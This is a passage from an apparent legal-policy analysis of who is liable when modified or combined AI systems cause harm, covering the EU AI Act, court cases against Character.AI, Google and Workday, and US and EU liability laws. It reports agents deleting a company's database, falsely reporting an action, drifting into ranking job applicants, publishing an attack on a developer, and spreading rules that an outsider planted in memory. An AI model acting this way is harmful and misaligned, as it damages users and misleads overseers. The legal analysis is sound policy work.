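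A safety report on the underlying model is a poor guide to how an assembled agent will behave. It may show how often the model refuses a dangerous request in conversation, but the deletion at PocketOS depended on a token in a file, an API without a delay and a scaffold that let the command through. Add-ons make an agent even harder to assess. OpenClaw users can extend their agents with "skills" written by strangers, and Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, cite a finding that over 90% of the popular skills in OpenClaw's marketplace failed a security review. They add that skills that pass review individually can still cause harm in combination.

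### When nobody chose the purpose

Article 25 of the AI Act would not have changed anyone's duties in either incident, even if the Act's high-risk rules had already applied, because repairing software and writing blog posts are not listed as high-risk uses. A bigger problem arises when an agent drifts into a listed use, since the article's third trigger, a change of purpose, is written for cases where somebody made the change.

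Suppose a small company connects an agent to its recruitment mailbox and tells it to keep the inbox under control. For a month the agent files CVs and schedules interviews, which the Act exempts. Then 300 people apply for one job. The agent writes a note in its memory file to answer the most promising applicants first, and it never gets to the last 200. It is now ranking candidates, which is a high-risk use, but the company sees only that the inbox is tidy.

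No document shows that anyone intended the agent's new purpose. The scaffold's developer advertised a general office assistant, the company asked for its inbox to be tidied, and the model's developer knew about neither. The memory file does record the new purpose, but only a provider's intentions count under the Act, and the agent is not a provider.

The simplest reading is that the purpose changes when the company finds out what the agent is doing and lets it continue. From then on a person has chosen the use, and the company becomes the provider. This is fair to companies that could not have known, but it rewards those that never check what their agents are doing. The Act requires deployers to monitor only systems that are already high-risk, so nobody has to check whether an ordinary agent has become high-risk.

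An authority could instead infer the purpose from the agent's access. A company that lets an agent read applications and send replies has made some kind of selection likely, whatever it instructs the agent to do. But this reading would make it harder to distinguish intended purpose from foreseeable misuse, and it would also cover many office agents that have never ranked anyone.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat many general-purpose agents as high-risk from the start, unless their providers consistently exclude the listed uses. But a written exclusion does little when an agent ranks applicants without the customer asking it to. The software would have to enforce the exclusion, for example with a check that stops the agent from comparing applicants.

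If the Commission treats agents that work together as a single system, as it would the hiring tool split into two modules, a company could not avoid the high-risk rules by having one agent summarise applications and another choose whom to invite. That would still leave open who the system's provider is. One customer put the two hiring modules together, and staff at the hospital with four vendors knew that they had connected the products, but two agents from different suppliers might start exchanging work by email without anyone having linked them.

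Shapira and colleagues observed a small version of this when an outsider planted a set of rules in one agent's memory and that agent shared them with a second agent without being asked. The second agent's owner had neither chosen the rules nor connected the two agents for that purpose. Assessing either agent alone a week earlier would not have revealed the problem.

The most workable approach is probably to make the operator responsible for knowing what an agent does with its access. The recruitment company could meet that duty by reading the memory file once a week and checking a sample of unanswered applications. It could then notice that 200 people never received a reply, even without understanding the model.

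### Agent identifiers

The Shamblog calls for rules that would identify AI agents, make their ownership traceable and hold operators liable, and for a requirement that online platforms enforce those rules. Shapira and colleagues note that the US standards agency NIST named agent identity as a priority when it launched an initiative on agent standards in February 2026.

A platform could require a label on every automated account and keep the operator's name and contact details on file. It would not have to publish the name. GitHub could pass a complaint on to the operator, suspend all of that operator's agents together, or reveal the operator's identity if a court ordered it. Shambaugh could then have asked someone for a correction on the first day.

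Labels that distinguish agents from people can be wrong in both directions. The operators who cause the most trouble would register their agents as people, and some people pose as bots. Shambaugh cites an estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. To make labels reliable, a platform would have to verify every user's identity, but many people have good reasons to write code or criticise a company anonymously. To get answers, Shambaugh himself invited the agent's operator to contact him anonymously.

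An identifier also helps only if the agent uses it. Railway could have delayed any deletion that came from an account labelled as an agent, but the agent at PocketOS used the company's own token, so its request would not have had that label. Delaying every deletion, as Railway now does, works regardless of who sends the request.

### Logs

Good logs would have settled disputes about whether MJ Rathbun's operator ordered the attack, which model wrote it and who added each line to the personality file. Without them, Shambaugh had to infer what he could from the timing of public actions on GitHub.

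Records kept by the services an agent uses are more trustworthy than the operator's logs or the agent's own account. An operator can delete or rewrite a log on their own machine, and an agent's account may be false, as when Ash reported deleting an email that was still there. Railway's server can show which token made a request and when, but not what led the agent to make it. For that, an investigator would also need the scaffold's record of what the model had read and the commands it wrote.

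Complete logs would contain much private material. Ash's logs would include the secret that the researcher wanted deleted and emails from people who had not consented. A coding agent's logs would include the customer's code and possibly the customer's passwords. Operators could reduce the privacy risk by logging actions without the full text of messages, and by keeping details for longer only when an action is irreversible. A record that the agent deleted a volume, with the preceding few minutes of text, would have been enough for Crane.

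### Provenance records and shares of responsibility

Hu and colleagues want to go further and record the provenance of an agent's actions: which component contributed what, who maintains that component, and what each party knew at the time. They then want to calculate each party's responsibility from the record. They start with how much a party contributed to the harm:

contribution of a party = probability of the harm as events happened − probability of the harm without that party's relevant decisions

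A party bears responsibility in proportion to its contribution, provided that a reasonably informed company in its position should have foreseen the harm. A company therefore cannot avoid responsibility by failing to investigate. The shares add up to 1, and any responsibility that cannot be assigned to a particular party goes to what the paper calls the institutional layer, the bodies that could have closed that gap through standards, certification or monitoring.

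The foreseeability test is the most useful part of this, and it fits the PocketOS case well. Railway should have foreseen accidental deletions, because it had already guarded against them on its website. PocketOS should have foreseen that it might need a copy of its data stored elsewhere.

The arithmetic is less helpful. Suppose the data would have been safe if any one of four things had been different: the model's choice of action, Cursor's guardrails, Railway's API or PocketOS's handling of the token. Changing any one of them lowers the probability of the harm from 1 to 0, so each of the four parties has a contribution of 1. If all of them should have foreseen the loss, they share the responsibility equally, even though one precaution might have taken an afternoon and another years of research. The opposite problem arises if two agents independently delete the same database. The data would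 still be lost without either one of them, so both contributions are 0 and the arithmetic assigns all the responsibility to the institutional layer.

The result also depends on which alternative one compares with the party's decision. Cursor contributed a great deal compared with a tool that blocks every deletion, but it may have contributed much less compared with an ordinary command line, which runs whatever the programmer types. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the contribution is a theoretical quantity, which investigators could only approximate by replaying events and switching components off. Even with that approximation, a judge would have to choose which alternative to use for the comparison.

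The EU's AI Liability Directive, which the paper treats as law, was never adopted. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The paper argues that the directive's presumption of fault cannot apply to harm that arises from a combination of components, but an injured person in the EU cannot rely on that presumption even when a single component causes the harm.

Provenance records would be useful even if nobody used them to calculate shares of responsibility, because an injured person usually can't see who supplied which part of an agent. But they cost money, and Hu and colleagues observe that testing a combination of parts benefits everyone while only the company that does it pays. They therefore suggest making such records a condition of selling agents and components. That rule could cover Anthropic, Cursor and Railway, but it would not have covered MJ Rathbun's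 operator, who downloaded a free scaffold and sold nothing.

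## Character.AI and Google: suing the supplier behind a product in the United States

The car-rental firms that lost their bookings had a contract with PocketOS but not with its suppliers. American law sometimes lets an injured person sue a supplier without a contract. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued Google, which had not released the app, arguing that the technology inside it came from Google.

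### What Garcia alleged

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the ruling in which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case go ahead, sets out Garcia's account. Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when it was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. Users talk to "characters", chatbots that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals, and Sewell mostly chose figures from Game of Thrones. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn and gave up basketball. His therapist, who did not know about the app, put his problems down to social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it, wrote to one of the characters and died by suicide soon afterwards.

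The app's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised concerns that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. According to Garcia, the two men began their start-up while still at Google, and its model was invented and first built there. They left in November 2021 and launched the app about a year later. In May 2023, Google began supplying the company with cloud computing, including the specialised chips that ran its model. In August 2024, Google licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders in a deal worth $2.7 billion.

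On this account, Google knew far more about the risk than most suppliers do, because it had already decided that similar technology was not fit for the public. Google disputes the account. Its spokesperson told the legal news service Law360 that the two companies are entirely separate and that Google made no component of the app (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

### What the judge allowed in May 2025

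The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case before anyone had heard evidence. A judge deciding such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers whether they would support a valid claim. Letting the case continue is not a finding that the allegations are true or that anyone is liable.

Garcia's main claim against Google was that it had made a component of a defective product. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable for harm done by the finished product in two situations:

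1. The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
2. The maker took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

A brake pad that crumbles is an example of a defective component. If the pad is sound, but its maker helps a car company fit it to a car that is too heavy for it, the maker could be liable for its part in the integration. Ordinary cooperation does not count as substantial participation in the integration. In a 2006 case that the judge cited, a firm had designed seats with the carmaker Saturn, and the court found that this alone was not enough, since most components are designed to work inside something else.

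The judge rejected one version of Garcia's theory, reasoning that Google would have supplied no component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. An earlier court had reached the same conclusion about drug companies whose labels a generic manufacturer had copied. But Garcia also alleged that the model itself came from Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app. The judge pointed to the cloud service as evidence of substantial participation. Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without it.

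The reliance on cloud computing is the weakest part of this reasoning. A power company supplies electricity that a factory can't run without, but it doesn't help design what the factory makes. Sewell also started using the app the month before the cloud partnership began, so the cloud service may have supported later versions but can't have shaped the one he first downloaded. Other courts are free to disagree, since a federal district court's ruling does not bind them.

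The judge also let Garcia claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its models, and on computing services that Google had tailored to Character.AI. The judge distinguished those services from Twitter's, which anybody could use and which were at issue in a Supreme Court case about Islamic State.

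Two of the defendants' arguments would have protected both Google and Character.AI. The first was that the app was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. The judge allowed the product claims as far as they arose from the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' human mannerisms, but not from the ideas expressed in a conversation. The second was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, which the judge was not yet prepared to hold. Garcia lost only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

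### How the case ended

A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that the parties had agreed to settle. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the settlement covers Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four other cases. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies disclosed no terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

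The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). In late February, law firms were still arguing over fees from the settlement, which Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* described as pending. No court decided whether Google had supplied a component, whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death.

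### The component rule applied to AI models

Suppose a small company sells an app that answers parents' questions about children's medicines. The company could fine-tune an open-weight model on pharmacy leaflets or send each question to a hosted model. Then the app recommends a dangerous dose and a child falls ill.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the same file for everyone and usually has no part in building the app, so the family would have to show that the model itself was defective. The developer might cite the Garcia ruling to argue that publicly available technology is not a component. That argument should fail, because the ruling concerned technology that resembled Google's, whereas this app contains the developer's actual parameters. The family would find it harder to prove that getting one dosage wrong makes a general model defective, or that the fault was there before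 the fine-tuning. Open weights help them with the second point, because their expert can download the original model and ask it the same question.

With a hosted model, the family may find that the developer has replaced the version that gave the answer. But the developer is more vulnerable to the claim that it took part in the integration. If it sold the app company the same access as everyone else, as OpenAI apparently did with the maker of the talking teddy bear, it did less than the firm that designed Saturn's seats. If its engineers helped tune the model for questions about dosage, a court could find that it had substantially participated.

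### When somebody else has changed the product

A manufacturer can also argue that the product that caused the harm was no longer the one it sold. In Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980), New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturer of a plastics-moulding machine was not liable after a worker's hand went through a hole in the safety gate, which the factory that bought the machine had cut to suit its own production. But in Liriano v. Hobart (1998), a case about a meat grinder with its guard removed, the same court held that a manufacturer can still be liable for failing to warn of the danger of such a change. States differ on how far a manufacturer has to plan for changes it could foresee.

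The developer of the open-weight model would have a good defence if the app company had deliberately trained the model to stop telling parents to consult a pharmacist. The defence would be weak if the company had only trained it on leaflets, because developers release open weights to allow that kind of training. If harmless training accidentally made the model less cautious, the meat-grinder case is more relevant. Researchers have reported this effect since 2023, and a developer that knows of it has good reason to warn about it.

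If the app company adapted a hosted model through the developer's own fine-tuning service, the developer would struggle to argue that the app company alone was responsible for the change. But the app company can still change the model's behaviour a great deal through its instructions. Telling the model to always give a dose and never mention a doctor is similar to cutting a hole in the gate.

### Foreseeable misuse

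A chair maker knows that people stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so it can't escape liability for a seat that collapses by arguing that chairs are for sitting on. But it does not have to make the chair safe for someone who balances it on the roof of a car.

A parent who asks the medicine app about a baby, although its instructions cover only children over two, is misusing it in a predictable way, like someone who stands on a chair. The app company should expect this, but whether the model's developer should too depends on what it knew about the app. A developer that hosts its model can learn more from the requests it receives. An open-weight developer has to rely on public evidence, which may be plentiful, as it was for sexual deepfakes by the time Flux came out.

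In Garcia, the alleged harm involved almost no misuse. The app was rated for the teenager's age, he used it in the way its design encouraged, and Google employees had allegedly foreseen that users would attach too much meaning to a chatbot's words.

A negligence claim under Florida law requires that the defendant was in a position to control the foreseeable risk. A developer that hosts its model keeps that control, but one that releases the weights loses it. A claim against an open-weight developer would therefore have to concern how it trained and tested the model, what it warned about, and whether it should have published the weights.

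### Workday: the vendor as the employer's agent

In Mobley v. Workday, job applicants are suing a software vendor, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. They do not have to argue that the product was a defective component. Much of their case rests on disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice puts one group at a disadvantage.

American employment law mostly applies to employers, and Workday did not employ or refuse to employ the applicants who sued it. The court nevertheless accepted in 2024 that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent. Federal discrimination laws include agents in their definition of "employer", according to the law firm Maynard Nexsen. The law firm Akin explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) that the applicants had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to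 Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited people for its customers.

The idea predates software. If a factory owner pays a contractor to interview applicants and reject the unsuitable ones, the contractor can't reject all the women and then defend itself by saying that only the factory hires people. On this theory, Workday's exposure to liability depends on how much of the hiring decision its customers delegated to it. A vendor could reduce its exposure by selling a tool that only files applications. The developer of a language model inside the vendor's tool would be harder to hold liable, because the employers delegated nothing to it directly.

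In filings of 10 November 2026, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Workday argues that the three features at issue came from two different companies, used different training data, and work only as each customer switches them on and configures them. Two employers may therefore repurpose the same software into different screening processes. This could help Workday show that the applicants' claims have too little in common for one trial, even if it does not show that Workday is blameless.

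The case has survived several attempts to narrow it. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to join a nationwide group claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. HR Dive reported that Workday has argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, but the age claim was still in the case in November 2026. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that claims under California law can also proceed because the company is headquartered there.

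In its November filings, Workday asks the judge to break up the age group and to refuse the applicants' request to sue as nationwide classes, which it says would include millions of people. The hearing on class status is scheduled for March 2027, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). As in Garcia, no court has yet decided whether the vendor did anything wrong.

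### How three laws treat the party that modifies a system

Lawmakers have begun to write some of these rules into legislation. The table compares a California statute, a US Senate bill and a Colorado statute as they stood in early December 2026.

| | California's AB 316 | Federal AI LEAD Act | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Introduced in September 2025, not passed | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
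| Party that modifies the system | Loses one defence, as do developers and users | Liable as a developer after a substantial modification | Becomes a developer if the change brings the system under the law |
| Original developer | Can still point to the modifier's fault | Not strictly liable for harm caused solely by the modification | No longer counts as the developer if the change alters the system's use |

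#### California

Under AB 316, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*.

The company with the medicine app could therefore not tell a Californian court that the model had acted by itself. It could still argue that the original developer was more to blame, or that nobody could have foreseen such an answer. In practice, it could use much of the evidence that a model is unpredictable to support the foreseeability argument. AB 316 stops everyone in the chain from blaming the machine, but it does not determine how they should divide the blame among themselves. In a letter to the governor published by the University of San Diego (2025),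 supporters presented the bill as a modest change that clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be.

#### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley, would create a federal right to sue over harmful AI products. It would make developers liable for careless design and inadequate warnings, and strictly liable for a system that is unreasonably dangerous when somebody uses or misuses it in a foreseeable way. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modified the system, or if it caused the harm by intentionally using the system contrary to its intended use.

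A substantial modification is a deliberate change that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that alters the system's purpose, function or design. Excluding changes the developer reasonably anticipated closes a gap in the EU's Article 25. A developer that forbids hiring tools in its terms of service but expects customers to build them could not rely on the prohibition. The developer of an open-weight model would likewise be answerable for ordinary fine-tuning that it had invited. It could rely on the exception for substantial modifications if someone deliberately removed the safeguards, unless a court decided that this too was predictable by now.

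It is less clear how the definition would apply to a hosted model. The bill's test depends on what the developer anticipated when the product "left the control of the developer", and a hosted model arguably never leaves that control.

Under the bill, a deployer can also be liable in place of the original developer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and may then try to recover the money. An American company that built its app on an open-weight model from a developer with no American presence would take on that risk of liability. If the developer is in court and able to pay, the judge must release a deployer that did not modify or misuse the system. This gives companies a reason to choose suppliers that can pay damages.

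PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and a member of the new Congress would then have to reintroduce it. If enacted, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections.

#### Colorado

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The Trump administration was trying to pre-empt state AI laws, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had also challenged the Colorado law in court. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the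 replacement on 14 May. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cautioned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. Congress has not passed a general law overriding state AI rules.

The old law required companies to assess and manage the risk of discrimination, whereas the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mainly requires them to share information about systems that materially influence important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing, loans and insurance claims. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on, where it is known to fail and when a material update is coming. Deployers must disclose that they are using such a system, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable.

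Anyone who deliberately changes a system's use so that it falls under the law becomes its developer, and the earlier developer stops being one. The maker of a component has no duties if somebody built it into such a system without the maker's actual knowledge. As with Article 25, a supplier is better off not finding out what its customers are building. Fine-tuning that weakens a model without changing its use does not change who the developer is.

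In the EU, a company that builds a CV-ranking tool on a general assistant becomes the tool's provider, even if it only uses the tool itself. In Colorado, a company that keeps the tool in-house is a deployer but not a developer. The assistant's maker can also avoid developer duties if it did not market the assistant for hiring decisions and its usage policy forbids them. In that case, rejected applicants would receive an explanation from the employer, but nobody would have a duty under the Colorado law to document the tool's limits.

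The law also affects lawsuits like Mobley by confirming that developers as well as deployers can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, which could spare applicants the argument about agency. Courts must divide fault between the two according to how much each contributed, but a developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. If a court found a vendor 30% and an employer 70% at fault for a $100,000 loss, the vendor would normally owe $30,000. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, liability under the old law was joint and several, which generally lets a claimant collect the whole sum from either party. The change protects vendors from paying for their customers' mistakes, but an applicant may lose most of the money if the employer has gone bankrupt.

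The law voids contract clauses that make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so vendors cannot shift their own share of liability onto the customer. A vendor that met its disclosure duties can still use a contract to protect itself against uses it never intended. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties, and until 2030 a company that breaks them will usually get 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general acts.

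## The EU's new product liability rules: who pays when a modified system causes harm

Under Colorado's new law, a rejected applicant may lose most of an award if the employer that owes it goes bankrupt. The EU's new liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), instead lets an injured person collect the whole sum from any liable company. It replaces the strict liability rules of 1985 for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original text put the start a day later, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes a recent correction.

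The directive expressly lists software as a product, whether it is installed on a phone, runs in the cloud or is sold by subscription. This includes AI systems, and a company that develops one is its manufacturer.

### An insulin app

Suppose a small firm buys a copy of a language model from its developer, with permission to train it further. The firm fine-tunes the model on diabetes leaflets and clinic notes, builds an app around it and sells the app under its own name. A patient asks the app how much insulin to take before dinner. Her doctor's plan gives 8 units, but the app recommends 18. Her blood sugar drops, and she faints on the stairs and breaks a hip.

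She can claim for the injury and for resulting losses, such as two months' wages. Psychological harm counts too if it is medically recognised and certified. She can claim for the glasses broken in the fall, but not for a laptop she used only for work. National law determines whether she gets anything for pain and suffering. In this example, her claim comes to 60,000 euros.

The firm might object that its app only gave information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice, applying the old rules, rejected a claim against an Austrian newspaper for a similar reason. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. But the app calculated a dose for one person from what she had typed, and under the directive software can cause damage "through its execution". A chatbot that repeats an incorrect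 leaflet is closer to the newspaper, and courts will have to decide where to draw the line between information and a product.

### Why the app firm is liable

The app firm is a manufacturer because it developed the app. It would be one even if another company had done all the work, because it put its own name on the app. It is responsible for the whole app, including any defective component it built in.

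The firm would owe the patient 60,000 euros regardless of how much it trained the model. This holds even if its fine-tuning is hundreds of thousands of times too small to make it the provider of a new model under the AI Act.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is meant for. People who rely on an app for insulin doses are entitled to expect a high level of safety. A notice telling them to check with a doctor would not protect the firm from liability, because a warning cannot by itself make an otherwise defective product safe.

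### When the model's developer is liable too

The model is a component of the app. If a defect in the model made the app defective, the model's developer is liable alongside the app firm, even if the developer did not help to design the app. In Florida, helping to design the app could make a supplier liable even if its component was sound.

An expert could ask the original model the patient's question. If it also answers 18 units, the patient has a reasonable case against the developer. The developer will reply that nobody is entitled to expect safe insulin doses from a general model. That argument would be less convincing if the developer had advertised the model for healthcare.

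If the original model outputs 8 and only the fine-tuned version outputs 18, the developer is in a better position. The patient could still argue that a model that becomes dangerous after ordinary training was unsafe from the start, since the developer sold it for that kind of training. The experiments on harmless fine-tuning data would help her only a little, because most of them measured whether models stopped refusing requests, not whether they gave wrong doses.

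### Defences

A company can escape liability by proving one of several defences. Four of them bear on modified AI systems.

| What the company has to prove | Who might use it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The defect probably arose after the product reached the market | The app firm or the model's developer | Fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control |
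| Nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available | The app firm or the model's developer | The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, and member states can restrict the defence |
| The design of the finished product, or its maker's instructions, caused the defect | The model's developer | Hard to argue if the original model makes the same mistake |
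| The defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect | A company that substantially modified someone else's product | Fine-tuning may leave no such part |

The defence about unaffected parts is for companies that change a product they did not make. Suppose a pharmacy chain adds a feature to the finished insulin app that estimates carbohydrates from photographs of meals, and supplies the modified app to its customers without the app firm's agreement. If this is a substantial modification, the chain counts as the modified app's manufacturer. It avoids liability if it can prove that the wrong dose came from the original calculator, which its feature did not change. But if the chain had put its own name on the app, it would also be a manufacturer for that reason, and the defence would not protect it.

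The directive takes its test for a substantial modification from product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the directive applies the first two of the Blue Guide's criteria, which are that the change to the product was unforeseen and that the hazard is different or greater.

A company that fine-tunes a model would find the defence hard to use. Fine-tuning can adjust parameters throughout a model, so the company may be unable to show that it left any part unchanged. It could prove that the original model gave the same wrong answer, but this would help only if a court treated a kind of behaviour as a "part" of the product. The insulin app's maker can't use the defence at all, because it is the manufacturer of the whole app.

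### Control after the sale

Under the directive, a software maker is considered in control of its product for as long as it can supply updates, whereas a kettle maker usually loses control when it sells the kettle. If the app firm sells a safe app in January and makes it dangerous with an update in July, it can't defend itself by showing that the January version was safe.

The same applies to a developer that hosts its model and replaces the version behind the app. A developer that sold a copy of the parameters has a better argument that its control ended on delivery, since it can't change the copy remotely. The position is less clear if that developer regularly offers its customers improved versions.

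The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have supplied an update necessary for safety and didn't can be liable for the resulting harm. If the patient carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the injury, a court may reduce her compensation.

A manufacturer's control also covers changes it authorises or consents to. In the insulin case, the developer sold the app firm permission to fine-tune. On a broad reading, the fine-tuning was therefore within the developer's control, and the developer can't argue that the defect arose later. That reading would expose every developer that sells fine-tuning rights to claims over what its customers do with them.

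A recital supports a narrower reading, under which a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone connecting another product merely by making the connection possible or failing to forbid it. But the recital concerns connections and components, and a paid licence to retrain a model goes further than a failure to forbid retraining. I expect this to be one of the first points that developers and their insurers dispute.

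An app that went on sale in 2025 stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update after the new rules take effect may bring it under them, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product reaches the market, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### How the companies share the bill

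The patient can demand the full 60,000 euros from either the app firm or the developer if both are liable. If she collects it from the app firm and a court later sets the developer's share at 40%, the app firm can reclaim 24,000 euros from the developer. If the app firm is bankrupt, she can collect everything from the developer, which will probably never recover the app firm's share of 36,000 euros. National law determines how the companies divide the cost.

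A contract between the companies can't reduce the patient's compensation, but it can affect who finally pays it. The European Union allows a micro or small software supplier to agree with its customer that the customer won't reclaim the compensation from it. That suits a three-person company selling a component to a carmaker, but AI suppliers are often very large companies selling to start-ups. Whether a large developer can get the same protection through its standard terms will depend on national law.

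If the developer is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the model's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

### Getting the evidence

The patient has to prove her injury, the defect and the causal link between them. She has a screenshot and a hospital record, while the companies have the training data, test results and logs.

Once the patient has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including by compiling it into a new document. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees the evidence. If the app firm fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to, the court presumes that the app was defective. It also presumes this if she shows that the app obviously malfunctioned or that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this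 kind of injury. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help her win compensation, even though it happened long before she fainted.

If the technology is so complex that she still can't prove her case after disclosure, she has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes the case difficult. The companies can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

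The disclosure rules apply to defendants, and national law decides whether the claimant can obtain records from a company she hasn't sued. This gives her a reason to sue the model's developer as well, even if she expects the app firm to pay.

An app firm is liable for a defect in its fine-tuned model whether or not it knew about the defect. A firm that never tested the model has no damaging report to disclose, but it gains much less from its ignorance than it would under a rule based on what it knew. Testing before the sale costs the firm less than not testing if it prevents even a few injuries like this one.

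### The same injury with a free model

Suppose instead that a university team trained the model and posted it online, with its source code, for anyone to use and change. The team charges nothing and runs no business around it. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so the patient has no claim against the team under these rules.

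The app firm still owes her 60,000 euros, even if the original model makes the same mistake, because the firm put the model into a commercial product. The firm can't use the directive to recover any of that money from the university. If the firm is bankrupt, she may receive nothing unless her country has a compensation scheme, which the directive permits but doesn't require.

The position is less clear when a company gives away an open-weight model. Supply is commercial if the company charges a price, or if it takes personal data in exchange and uses them for more than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Free supply can also be commercial if it has a business character, so the rules might well cover a developer that releases a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service. The exemption also assumes that people can freely use, modify and redistribute the software,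 which some open-weight licences restrict.

### An agent that loses a client's money

Suppose a different company fine-tunes a model, connects it to payment tools and sells it under its own name as a financial agent. A client gives the agent her bank login and asks it to pay 1,200 euros in rent. The agent sends 12,000 euros to a stranger, who disappears.

The directive treats the agent as a product and its seller as a manufacturer, but she can't use it to recover the lost money. The directive doesn't cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries but not for lost money. If the agent had also wiped her family photographs, she could claim the cost of restoring them.

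Her bank may also refuse to pay. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that clients who give an agent their login details would bear such losses, ActuIA reports. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* make the customer responsible if an agent misinterprets instructions, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it". Agents must identify themselves and label their traffic, and the bank can block them at its discretion.

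The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the same day that it was keeping outside agents out of customer accounts (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*). Other American banks have taken a similar position on losses. Wells Fargo introduced terms on 24 November that make customers responsible for their agents' mistakes (Colliander, 2026, *Bankerna*), and The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes the same change at several major banks.

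New York law governs the JPMorgan website terms. Even if a European bank used the same wording, the client couldn't use the directive to challenge it, because the directive's ban on contract terms that limit liability protects only people with a claim under the directive.

The banks can fairly argue that they neither built nor chose the agent, and that a mistaken instruction can look the same as a genuine one. But their terms only settle matters between the bank and its customer. The customer can still sue the agent's seller for breach of contract or negligence, as far as national law and the seller's terms allow, though without the directive's help on evidence.

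Several of those harmed in the earlier cases would also have no claim under the directive. It doesn't cover discrimination alone, so an applicant whom a CV-ranking tool treats unfairly would have to claim under another law. It wouldn't help the householder whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a burst pipe. PocketOS could not have claimed for its deleted database, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

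### Why the AI Act can release a developer that remains liable

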